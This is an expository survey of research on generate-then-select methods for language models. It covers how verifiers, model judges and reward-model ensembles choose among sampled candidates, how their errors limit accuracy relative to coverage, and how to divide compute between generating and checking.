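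Any capable language model can verify solutions with a suitable prompt, but training helps. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had a small model solve training problems and a stronger one, GPT-4o, check the solutions with access to the reference solution. They kept only the checks whose verdict agreed with the answer key, balanced the "Yes" and "No" verdicts, and fine-tuned the small model on them. The trained verifier works without reference solutions and matched an untrained version of the same model with as little as one sixteenth of the compute. Like other labels based on final answers, the filter keeps some checks that approve faulty reasoning.

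### Two hundred candidates with fifty checks each

The strongest early evidence that a model can select among its own answers comes from Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, as both generator and verifier. The system works as follows:

1. It draws 200 candidates.
2. It checks each candidate up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looks for errors and gives a verdict.
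3. It averages the verdicts. If the top three candidates score within 5% of one another and disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. LiveBench is a collection of recent test questions, and its reasoning part consists of logic and spatial puzzles.

| Benchmark | Questions | One sample | Majority vote of 200 | Checking 200 | Some candidate correct |
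|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

Checking beat voting on all four sets, and voting over 1,000 candidates instead of 200 made almost no difference. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 candidates answered 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. Checking scored the correct candidate at 98% and every candidate that answered 1 at 36% or lower. But the results come from a single run, and the AIME gain is only four questions.

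Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions with at least one correct candidate, accuracy rose with the number of candidates, even though more candidates should make selection harder by giving the verifier more wrong solutions to reject. They attribute this to differences in quality among correct solutions. Some may skip a step or contain a harmless slip, and a larger pool is more likely to include one that is fully rigorous and easy to verify.

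The pairwise comparisons mattered most on MATH, where the top three candidates had an average score of almost 90%. Without the comparisons, checking produced 457 correct answers, three fewer than voting. Language models often overlook an error when they read one solution, but they find it more easily when they know where to look, such as the point where two solutions diverge.

Even so, the system returned a wrong answer to 28 MATH questions and 40 reasoning questions for which it had a correct candidate. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it cost about $650 per AIME question, or $200 if a cheaper first round discards weak candidates. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier cut the cost to $12, but the number of correct MATH answers fell to 456, slightly below voting.

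### Combining weak verifiers

A system can also run many different verifiers once each, rather than one verifier many times. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a method that combines 33 open reward models and model judges. Averaging their scores works poorly because some verifiers are much more accurate than others. Weighting each verifier by its accuracy works better, but learning the weights normally requires many labelled answers.

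Weaver estimates accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It converts each score to an accept or reject vote and drops uninformative verifiers. It then assumes that the remaining ones make independent errors on correct candidates and on wrong ones. In a simple case, half of all candidates are correct and a verifier with accuracy a is equally accurate on both kinds. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

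a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = ½ + ½(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Suppose that verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of candidates, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The products of the bracketed terms are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so verifier 1 is 90% accurate if it does better than chance. Verifiers 2 and 3 are then 80% and 60% accurate. A simple vote would reject a candidate that only verifier 1 accepts, even though the odds that the candidate is correct are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 3 to 2.

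The real method also allows different error rates on correct and wrong candidates, and it uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many candidates are correct. With 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B, it gave these results:

| Benchmark | One sample | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
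| MMLU College (general knowledge) | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro (harder general knowledge) | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |

On average, Weaver closed 79% of the gap between voting and coverage. In the same tests, a model that checked its own answers scored 78.1% on MATH-500, about the same as it scored with a single sample.

But the result may not transfer well. Iyengar used released Weaver scores to choose among 4 to 64 candidates from an older Llama model. This gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, but only about 43% on a larger set of GPQA questions, where a single call to a randomly chosen judge gave 46% to 49%. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Two verifiers that make the same mistakes agree very often, and the method would treat that agreement as a sign of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing gains from adding verifiers, which they attribute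 to shared biases on hard questions.

### Finer scores, repeated calls and several criteria

A judge that grades from 1 to 5 often gives two candidates the same grade. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids these ties by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose a judge assigns 60% probability to a grade of 5 and 40% to a 4 for one candidate, and 80% and 20% for another. It would most likely grade both as 5, but their expected grades are 4.6 and 4.8.

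They applied this to agent runs on version 2 of Terminal-Bench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. One task was to speed up a database query. In the correct run, the agent compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. In the failed run, it tested only on a database it had made itself. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary judge preferred the correct run 12 times and tied 88 times, so it would have been right about 56 times with ties broken at random. Expected grades were right 69 times on the 5-point scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale.

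The method has two further parts. It averages repeated evaluations, and it scores three criteria separately: whether the run meets the requirements, whether the output is as expected, and whether the logs are free of errors. Each part raised the share of pairs that the judge ranked correctly:

- 20 score levels instead of one raised it from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- 16 evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%.
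- All three criteria together gave 78.3%, compared with 76.4% for the best single criterion.

Comparing every pair of candidates takes a lot of compute, so the system first compares each candidate with two others and then compares all candidates with a few leaders. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

With five GPT-5.5 runs per task, selection raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%, while coverage was 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues drew one patch from each of three models, which solved 76.1% of the issues on average. Selection raised this to 78.2%, and coverage was 84.4%. The best of the three models alone solved 76.8%, so selecting among all three solved seven more issues out of 500. These gains are useful, but they close only 38% of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage on Terminal-Bench and 25%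 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Averaging repeated evaluations removes random variation but leaves any consistent preference for a wrong candidate. Buvanesh and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately. For a pair of one correct and one wrong candidate, let Z be 1 if the system scores the wrong one at least as high as the correct one, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the chance that Z is 1 (elsewhere, p is the generator's single-sample accuracy). The ranking error is the average of p over all such pairs.

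Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and the average of Z² is also p. The variance of Z is the average of Z² minus the square of the average of Z, or p − p². Therefore

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias, which is large when the system nearly always misranks the pair. The second is the variance, which is largest when the system is equally likely to rank the pair correctly or incorrectly.

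In this invented example, the judge's grades favour the correct candidate by one point on average in pair A and the wrong candidate by one point on average in pair B. The difference between two single grades has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging each candidate's score over 16 grades reduces that to 0.5.

| Pair | Grades averaged | Chance of misranking, p | Squared bias, p² | Variance, p(1 − p) |
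|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| A | 16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| B | 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Averaging fixes the ranking of pair A but makes the ranking of pair B worse. The ranking error over both pairs stays at 50%, but the share due to bias rises from 57% to 96%. Squared bias can also shrink with more grading, as it does for pair A, so it is not a fixed property of the judge.

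Buvanesh and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B as judges of their own answers on mathematics, code and puzzles, estimating p from 20 repetitions of the whole scoring procedure. Increasing the rounds of scoring from 10 to 20 reduced variance by 19% to 28% but changed squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Extrapolating the variance trend, they estimate that this share would reach 91% to 99% as compute grows.

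The extrapolated share is a limited measure of the judge's quality. With unlimited averaging, almost every pair ends up with a p near 0 or 1, so nearly all remaining error counts as bias even if the judge is very good. The level at which the error stops falling is more informative. For Qwen3.5-4B, the error after 20 rounds was still 17% on problems from the February 2025 HMMT and 23% on LiveCodeBench. These figures do not determine selection accuracy, because best-of-N returns only the top candidate, but they show that the judge still ranks many pairs in the wrong order.

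### Scoring candidates in random groups

Comparing candidates can reduce the bias itself. SCORPIO, a method proposed by Buvanesh and colleagues, shuffles the candidates, divides them into groups of four, and has the judge score each group in one call. It repeats this with new random groups and averages each candidate's scores. For 128 candidates, one round takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for scoring them one at a time.

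One HMMT problem is to find the smallest possible value of xyz, given three equations in positive numbers x, y and z. The correct answer is 1/576, but 67 of the 128 candidates answered 576 and only 45 were right, so a majority vote would pick the wrong answer. The wrong solutions assume that x, y and z are greater than 1. When the judge scored one of them alone, it gave the top score of 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20. In one group that also contained the correct answer, the judge identified the disagreement, checked whether the numbers had to exceed 1, and found the unjustified assumption.

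SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method on mathematics and puzzles, and about the same as the others' on LiveCodeBench. It usually reached the same result with 17% to 42% less total compute. Larger groups were not always better. Groups of eight increased the bias on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because the judge finds it harder to compare that many programs at once.

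Across the two models and three benchmarks, selection accuracy still levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage at 128 candidates. The gap can also grow with the number of candidates. For GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, using an earlier method that compares candidates in pairs, it grew from about 5 points at 8 candidates to 11 at 128, because selection accuracy improved more slowly than coverage.

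A stronger model reduced the problem but did not remove it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing among eight of its own runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, levelled off about 9 points below coverage. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) also found a persistent gap when agents chose among their own runs on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks.

### Why asking more judges can lower precision

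Combining accept-or-reject verdicts by majority vote can make a verifier less precise. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen judge accepts a particular candidate. A majority of many judges accepts it almost always if q is above one half and almost never if q is below. The vote therefore reinforces the verdict most judges would give, even when that verdict is wrong.

Suppose half of the candidate answers to a problem are correct, and each judge accepts a correct one 90% of the time. The table compares wrong answers that most judges accept (q = 0.6) with ones that only a minority accept (q = 0.4).

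| | One judge | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates accepted | 90% | 99.9% |
| Wrong candidates accepted, q = 0.6 | 60% | 73% |
| Precision ceiling, q = 0.6 | 60% | 58% |
| Wrong candidates accepted, q = 0.4 | 40% | 27% |
| Precision ceiling, q = 0.4 | 69% | 79% |

The ceiling depends on the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. If T_k and F_k are these rates for a majority of k judges, Iyengar shows that k judges give a lower ceiling than one judge exactly when

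F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

Precision falls only if false acceptances grow by a larger factor than true acceptances.

Iyengar tested this with verdicts from eight model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers, a factor of 1.05, and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, a factor of 1.03. The condition therefore holds for the pooled figures. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the individual problems, but by so little that the average ceiling hardly moved. Selection accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra calls did little good or harm on MATH-500.

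On GPQA, the judges' errors were less widely shared. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. The average ceiling rose from 56.9% to 63.8%, and selection accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 3.3 points with 16.

A majority vote also discards information that an average keeps. If 60% of judges accept a wrong answer and 95% accept a correct one, a majority vote accepts both, but ranking by the average verdict puts the correct one first. Neither rule helps when more judges accept the wrong answer than the correct one.

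### Whether a different judge helps

If a judge's mistakes resemble the generator's, a judge from another model family might catch more of the generator's mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. They measured the benefit of a judge as its precision minus the generator's accuracy. Judges from another family gave the largest benefit on average, judges from the same family less, and models judging their own answers the least. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

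Lu and colleagues' measure pools all problems, which can mislead. A judge that accepted every answer to easy problems and rejected every answer to hard ones would have high precision without choosing between two answers to the same problem. But they checked the measure against actual sampling with up to ten attempts, and it predicted the gains well across 144 pairs of models.

Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

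*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates the effect of self-judgement more directly, though on questions about medical images. Every judge assessed the same wrong answers from six models without knowing which model had written them. Judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after the study adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

The cross-model test by Buvanesh and colleagues suggests that a judge's ability matters too. Replacing Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge of Qwen's answers raised selection accuracy from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. But GPT-OSS-20B is both stronger than Qwen3.5-4B and from a different family, and Qwen3.5-9B, a stronger model from the same family, also helped. Gemma-4-E4B better isolates the effect of family, because its bias on LiveCodeBench was about the same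 as Qwen3.5-4B's. The two judges disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, with Gemma right on 7.7% and Qwen right on 6.2%. Two judges of similar quality can thus make different mistakes, so combining them could improve accuracy.

A model can still improve on its own answers if verification adds something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways it can. Comparing candidates shows where they disagree, a judge can focus on one claim rather than the whole task, and an agent can look up a source or rerun a calculation when the original attempts did not.

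### Whether stronger generators make errors harder to spot

A better generator makes fewer errors, but its remaining errors may be more convincing. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and judges on 12 benchmarks. Judges rejected wrong answers from strong generators much less often than those from weak ones. Problem difficulty does not seem to explain this, because judges showed no clear trend in how often they rejected wrong answers as difficulty changed. They did accept correct answers more often on easier problems.

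Selection can therefore bring a weak generator closer to a strong one. Using GPT-4o as the judge cut the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B by 76%. But with strong generators, or on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o sometimes improved accuracy no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, because neither helped much.

Part of this effect could come from the acceptance threshold, as a similar effect did for reward models. The judges in the study by Zhou and colleagues only labeled answers correct or incorrect, so the results cannot distinguish a judge that is too lenient with strong models from one that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

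Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern with stronger models on recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three. Gemini and GPT-5 both did worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so a model's own errors are not always the hardest for it to find. A judge can also be useful when it is less capable than the generator. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the results of GPT-5.5, perhaps because command output and error logs give a judge evidence that a written argument does not.

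### Dividing compute between solving and checking

Checking uses compute that could go to more candidates. Singhi and colleagues measure the total cost of S solutions with V checks each as

C = S·(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution, and the generator and verifier are the same size. Their trained verifier wrote checks twice as long as the solutions, so λ is 2. With 32 checks, each solution then costs 65 units, and a budget that would pay for a majority vote of 130 solutions pays for only two checked ones.

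With the same number of solutions, the trained verifier was more accurate than voting, and it matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. With the same compute, voting was better until it levelled off at about 128 solutions. The table shows how much more compute generative verification needed to match voting's best result, and how much it needed for its reported gain over that result.

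| Generator and benchmark | Compute to match voting | Compute for the gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Almost double |

Checking was most valuable on hard problems, where the correct answer is less likely to win a vote. On most easy problems, it adds too little to justify the extra computation.

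When the budget C is large enough for checking, the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution should both grow with it, but the number of solutions should grow faster. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions was proportional to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, a system should draw about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

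This rule does not suit every task. Iyengar adapted it to the judges on MATH-500 and GPQA, counting each judge call as equal to generating one solution, and measured the loss relative to the best choice in hindsight. The rule lost 0.05 points on MATH-500 but 1.2 on GPQA. Always using one judge call lost 0.1 and 2.6 points respectively, and always using nine lost 1.7 and 3.8. A plan based on 32 labelled samples per trial question lost less than 0.1 points on both, because the samples showed how much extra judging helped on each kind of question.

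Verification becomes a better use of compute when the verifier is much smaller than the generator. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. On GPQA Diamond, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the compute used to generate the candidates. They trained it on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so a developer with a new kind of problem would probably have to run all 33 verifiers before training a small one.

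## What a generate-then-select system can deliver

The argument that verifier accuracy limits repeated sampling has three premises:

1. The system returns one of its candidates, so its accuracy cannot exceed coverage.
2. With a fixed, imperfect verifier, accuracy at large N approaches the verifier's precision among the candidates it prefers.
3. Drawing more samples does not reduce the verifier's error rates.

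If all three hold, then beyond some N only a better verifier or a better generator can raise accuracy.

### How well the premises hold

The bound set by coverage requires almost no assumptions. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) point out in *LLM-as-an-Improver* that the bound holds whether or not the candidates are independent.

The claim about large N also requires independent candidates and a fixed verifier. For best-of-N, Iyengar's proof further requires precision to converge to a single value as scores approach the top of their range.

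How soon accuracy gets close to the ceiling depends on the false-positive rate. If the verifier accepts at least 5% of wrong candidates on every problem, and correct ones more often than that, Iyengar's bound puts accuracy within 1% of its ceiling after 90 samples. If the rate is close to zero on many problems, the bound is much weaker and average accuracy may keep rising over many more samples. The public tests in CodeContests, for example, accept no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few.

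The third premise is true of verifiers that judge each candidate alone. As Stroebl and colleagues point out, resampling cannot lower the chance that such a verifier accepts a wrong answer. But some verifiers compare candidates, and comparing a new sample with an old one can reveal a mistake in the old one. SCORPIO, the group-scoring method of Buvanesh and colleagues, compares candidates in this way, though a persistent ranking bias kept its accuracy well below coverage.

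### Which failures come from selection

None of this establishes the N at which selection becomes the main problem. In Brown and colleagues' MATH experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, selection was already the main problem at 100 samples.

When a system draws only a few samples, missing correct candidates can cause more failures than poor selection. Tomihari and Ichikawa drew five programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and chose among them with the expected-grade method of Kwok and colleagues. With Gemma 4 31B as the generator, 117 problems had no correct candidate, and selection failed on only 14 others.

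The table makes the same division for several experiments. The middle two columns are percentages of all problems.

| Generator and benchmark | N | No correct candidate | Correct candidate not returned | Selection's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, LiveCodeBench | 5 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LiveCodeBench | 5 | 11.1 | 1.3 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench | 5 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 41% |
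| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 23 mathematics sets | 8 | 20.2 | 7.1 | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Weaver, MATH-500 | 100 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 100 | 17.1 | 42.4 | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MATH | 200 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 10,000 | 1.6 | 57.0 | 97% |

Selection caused fewer than half of the failures in every row with up to eight samples, and at least 71% in every row with 100 or more. The rows differ in much more than the number of samples, so they don't show exactly how many samples it takes for selection to cause most failures. For example, the LiveCodeBench selector had access to public test results, which makes selection easier. But the trend matches the formulas, because a small pool often contains no correct answer to a hard problem, while a large one usually does.

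### Lucky answers inflate selection's share

In the mathematics rows, the table counts a problem as a selection failure even if the only candidates that match its answer key are lucky guesses and no sound solution was available. Such problems belong in the "no correct candidate" column. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) warns that this risk is greatest at large N.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how easy the MATH answers are to guess, using the same 128 problems and stored samples as Brown and colleagues. They guessed the 1,000 most common answers in the MATH training set for every problem, and this list contained the right answer to 73% of the problems.

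All the Pythia models did worse than the list, so the 57% coverage that Pythia-160M reached with 10,000 samples is poor evidence of hidden mathematical ability. Yona and colleagues also read ten Pythia-12B solutions with the right final answer and found faulty reasoning in nine. One derived 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which was the correct answer to the problem.

For stronger models the result is harder to interpret. Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the problems with 1,000 samples, while ten of its samples plus the 990 most common answers covered 91%. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model either knows an answer or does little better than informed guessing, but the comparison shows only how much of the coverage guessing could explain. The common answers cover a problem whether or not the reasoning in the model's later samples is sound, and on GSM8K the rare correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct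 usually had valid reasoning.

Lucky matches would have to be very common to overturn the Llama-3-8B result. Even if all 20 problems that gained their first matching answer between 100 and 10,000 samples did so by luck, selection would still account for 41.5 of the 58.6 points of failure, or 71%. Selection's share would fall below half only if at least 36 of the 128 problems had nothing but lucky matches.

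A reliable automatic check of the reasoning would settle this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, a version of coverage that counts a candidate only if a model judge also approves its reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested this measure by separately corrupting the reasoning and the final answers of solutions. With two of the models it used, the measure collapsed when the final answer was wrong, then rose again when the solution carried the wrong answer through consistently. Such a judge checks the answer and its consistency with the rest of the solution more than it checks the reasoning.

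The gap between the two measures also fell from 19.7 points to 4.1 across two generations of solvers. The audit attributes this drop to CoT-Pass@K ending up close to ordinary coverage when most answers are right, rather than to a decline in guessing.

### When the generator is the limit

A perfect verifier adds nothing on a problem that the generator never solves. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, works out what this means when many problems share one budget. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that attempt number k + 1 is the first to succeed is

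p(1 − p)^k

The best plan gives each new attempt to the problem where it is most likely to produce the first correct answer. Take three problems whose chances of being solved on a single attempt are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0005, and a budget of 48 attempts. The best split is 7, 41 and 0, which solves 1.87 problems on average, compared with 1.57 for 16 attempts each. The hardest problem gets its first attempt only after the other two have had 100 between them.

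If attempts could be divided into fractions, the best number for a problem would be

ln(r/λ)/r, where r = −ln(1 − p)

or zero if r is below λ, a threshold that falls as the budget grows. In the example λ is about 0.006, and a problem with p of about 1.7% would get the most attempts. Problems much easier than that need fewer, and problems much harder aren't worth trying.

Many published methods instead give the hardest problems the most attempts. Bae found at least 13 such methods in a survey of 221 papers. On benchmarks that the model mostly solved, the best such rule achieved at least half of the possible gain over an equal split of attempts. On hard benchmarks, it achieved at most 13%, even when given the true success rates.

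It is hard to know which problems are hopeless. With a verifier but no information about individual problems, no policy that Bae tested beat taking turns among the unsolved ones. A policy that also used a related model's past success rates on the same problems raised the share solved on the hardest workload from 14% to 27%, at an average of 16 attempts per problem. This gain almost vanished when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong candidates. At that error rate, most accepted candidates on problems the generator rarely solves are wrong, and each one ends the search too early. Allocating attempts well therefore depends on an accurate verifier, even where the generator is the main limit.

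### Systems that write new candidates

A system can exceed the limit set by its first pool of candidates by revising or merging them. Tomihari and Ichikawa's repair method reuses the verifier's criticisms. The verifier grades each candidate against criteria it fixed before seeing any of them. If no candidate scores at least 0.5, or if at least three important judgments remain unresolved, the model writes three more: a repair of the top candidate, a repair of the runner-up, and a solution using a new approach. New programs must compile and pass the public tests. The verifier then chooses among those that do and the original top candidate.

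On LiveCodeBench, this repair method solved 18 of the 117 problems for which all five of Gemma's programs were wrong. It also returned wrong programs for 18 problems that had a correct one, compared with 14 for selection alone. It therefore solved 938 problems in total, the same as the number that had a correct program in the original pool. With Qwen3-32B, it solved 7 of the 215 problems that had no correct program and failed on 8 that had one. Repair beat selection alone in nine of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in four and lost in three, with each combination run only once.

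The comparison also doesn't show how much the criticism helped. Going from one program to five had already raised Gemma's coverage from 83.2% to 88.9%, so three more ordinary samples would probably have solved some of the 117 problems too.

Recursive self-aggregation merges candidates instead of repairing them. It draws many random subsets of the pool, asks the model to combine each into a better solution, and repeats this with the new pool. The result can be better than any candidate in the first pool, but the method still needs good verification. The model must recognise which parts to keep, and a bad candidate kept in one round affects all later ones. Buvanesh and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the pool grew. Adding SCORPIO's scores reversed this decline and improved results on coding tasks by 11 percentage points.

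An agent can also keep working on one attempt. Li and colleagues told agents to continue whenever they tried to stop, until they had used a set amount of context. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Agents also failed some tasks with a longer budget that they had solved with a shorter one. Some of these failures are due to chance, since each budget was a fresh run, but Li and colleagues also think the growing history disrupted the agents' original reasoning.

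Another way out of the pool is to change the generator. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, train a model for a single target problem, without any check on its answers to that problem. One copy of the model invents related practice problems, each with a reference program, and another tries to solve them. Running the reference program on test inputs gives the expected outputs. For a practice problem that the solver gets right with frequency m, the inventor's reward is

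1 − 2|m − ½|

This is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. One target problem gave a list of numbers and asked, for each number, for the largest divisor shared by any group of K numbers in the list that includes it. One of the practice problems was to count how many numbers in the list each divisor divides, which is a useful step towards the answer.

Yoshiyama and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it solved at least once, but in fewer than 70% of 512 attempts. Training without a verifier for the target problem raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points, mostly within ten steps. On problems with a success rate of 10% or less, training brought almost no gain. Ordinary sampling with the strongest verifiers did slightly better on these problems because the verifiers could still pick out a rare correct program.

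This is progress without a verifier for the target problem, but it fits the original conclusion, which allows for gains from a better generator. The method still depends on a reliable check, since an interpreter has to run the practice programs. It also needs a separate training run for every problem, so it makes sense only when each answer is valuable.

### Training against a verifier

More often, developers use the verifier during training, so that one sample is more likely to be right and less is left to select. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare this with training a model to imitate correct solutions. In their analysis a solution earns one point for every token left in its budget of H tokens once it has reached the right answer. With n training examples, the shortfall from the best attainable reward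 is, up to constants and in the worst case,

- at least H/√n for any method that only imitates
- at most H/n for a simple method that uses a verifier.

If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between them grows like √H. But the reward can be as large as H, so the gap shrinks as a share of the maximum. The theorem is therefore as much about how quickly a system reaches answers as about whether it reaches them.

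The result also depends on the starting model, which must write correct solutions of varying length and have a reasonable chance of doing somewhat better than its own average. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in common pretrained models. In their experiments with small Llama models, the advantage of verification grew with the token budget.

Training can also pass on the verifier's errors. Stroebl and colleagues note that developers use the same accept-or-reject filtering to choose training data for reasoning models, so false positives enter the data too. Wen and colleagues give a reason for optimism. They analyse a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards a solution if its final answer is right, then subtracts the average reward of a group of solutions and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. Let q be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, and let α and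 β be the chances that sound and faulty reasoning reach the right answer. The average result is

- (1 − q)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning
- −q(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning.

Training favours sound reasoning on average as long as α is larger than β, but that average includes the faulty solutions that got the wrong answer. Suppose that 1% of solutions to a hard problem are sound, and that sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 5%. The theorem holds, yet 85% of the rewarded solutions are faulty ones that reached the right answer by luck, and each gets the same reward as a sound solution with the right answer. If many of them share a trick, training can strengthen it.

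Experiments by Wen and colleagues support their more hopeful view. An untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model caught up with its trained version in ordinary coverage at moderately large N, but the trained version stayed ahead in CoT-Pass@K at every N up to 1,024. They checked their judge by hand, but the later audit is a reason for caution about any result that uses this measure.

### Choosing N, models and checking effort from a pilot

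The right number of samples depends on the problems, the generator and the verifier, so a developer has to measure all three together. Iyengar does this with a pilot:

1. Draw samples from each available generator, typically 8 to 64 per problem, on problems with known answers.
2. Run the verifier on every sample and record its verdicts or scores.
3. Predict the selection accuracy of each affordable combination of generators, sample numbers and verifier settings.
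4. Use the combination with the highest prediction.

The tests below used half of the problems as the pilot, with 32 samples each, and the other half as the test. The figures are percentage points lost relative to the best choice in hindsight. The simulated verifier judged real candidates, and Iyengar set its error rates.

| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, simulated verifier | CodeContests, real tests |
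|---|---|---|---|
| Plan from the pilot | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Divide the budget equally among models | 16.73 | 3.62 | 2.33 |
| Use the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost | 19.81 | 5.31 | 3.74 |

Always using the strongest model loses so much accuracy on MATH because one sample from Llama-3-70B uses about as much of the budget as eight from the 8B model. A budget of four 8B samples is therefore too small for even one attempt under this rule, while the pilot-based plan draws three samples from the 8B model and gets 36% right. On CodeContests, the two rules perform nearly equally, and with real tests the difference could be chance.

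The chosen plan can be good even when the predictions used to choose it are poor, because only their order matters. An error that raises every prediction by ten points, for example, leaves the order unchanged. On MATH, the largest prediction error at each budget averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen plan lost only 0.54 points.

A developer can estimate when sampling stops helping without an answer key. If the verifier accepts a share s of the candidates for a problem, and the system returns one of the accepted candidates at random, accuracy reaches 95% of its ceiling after about 3/s samples, or about 30 when s is 10%. Measuring the ceiling itself requires labels, because the acceptance rate includes both correct and wrong candidates.

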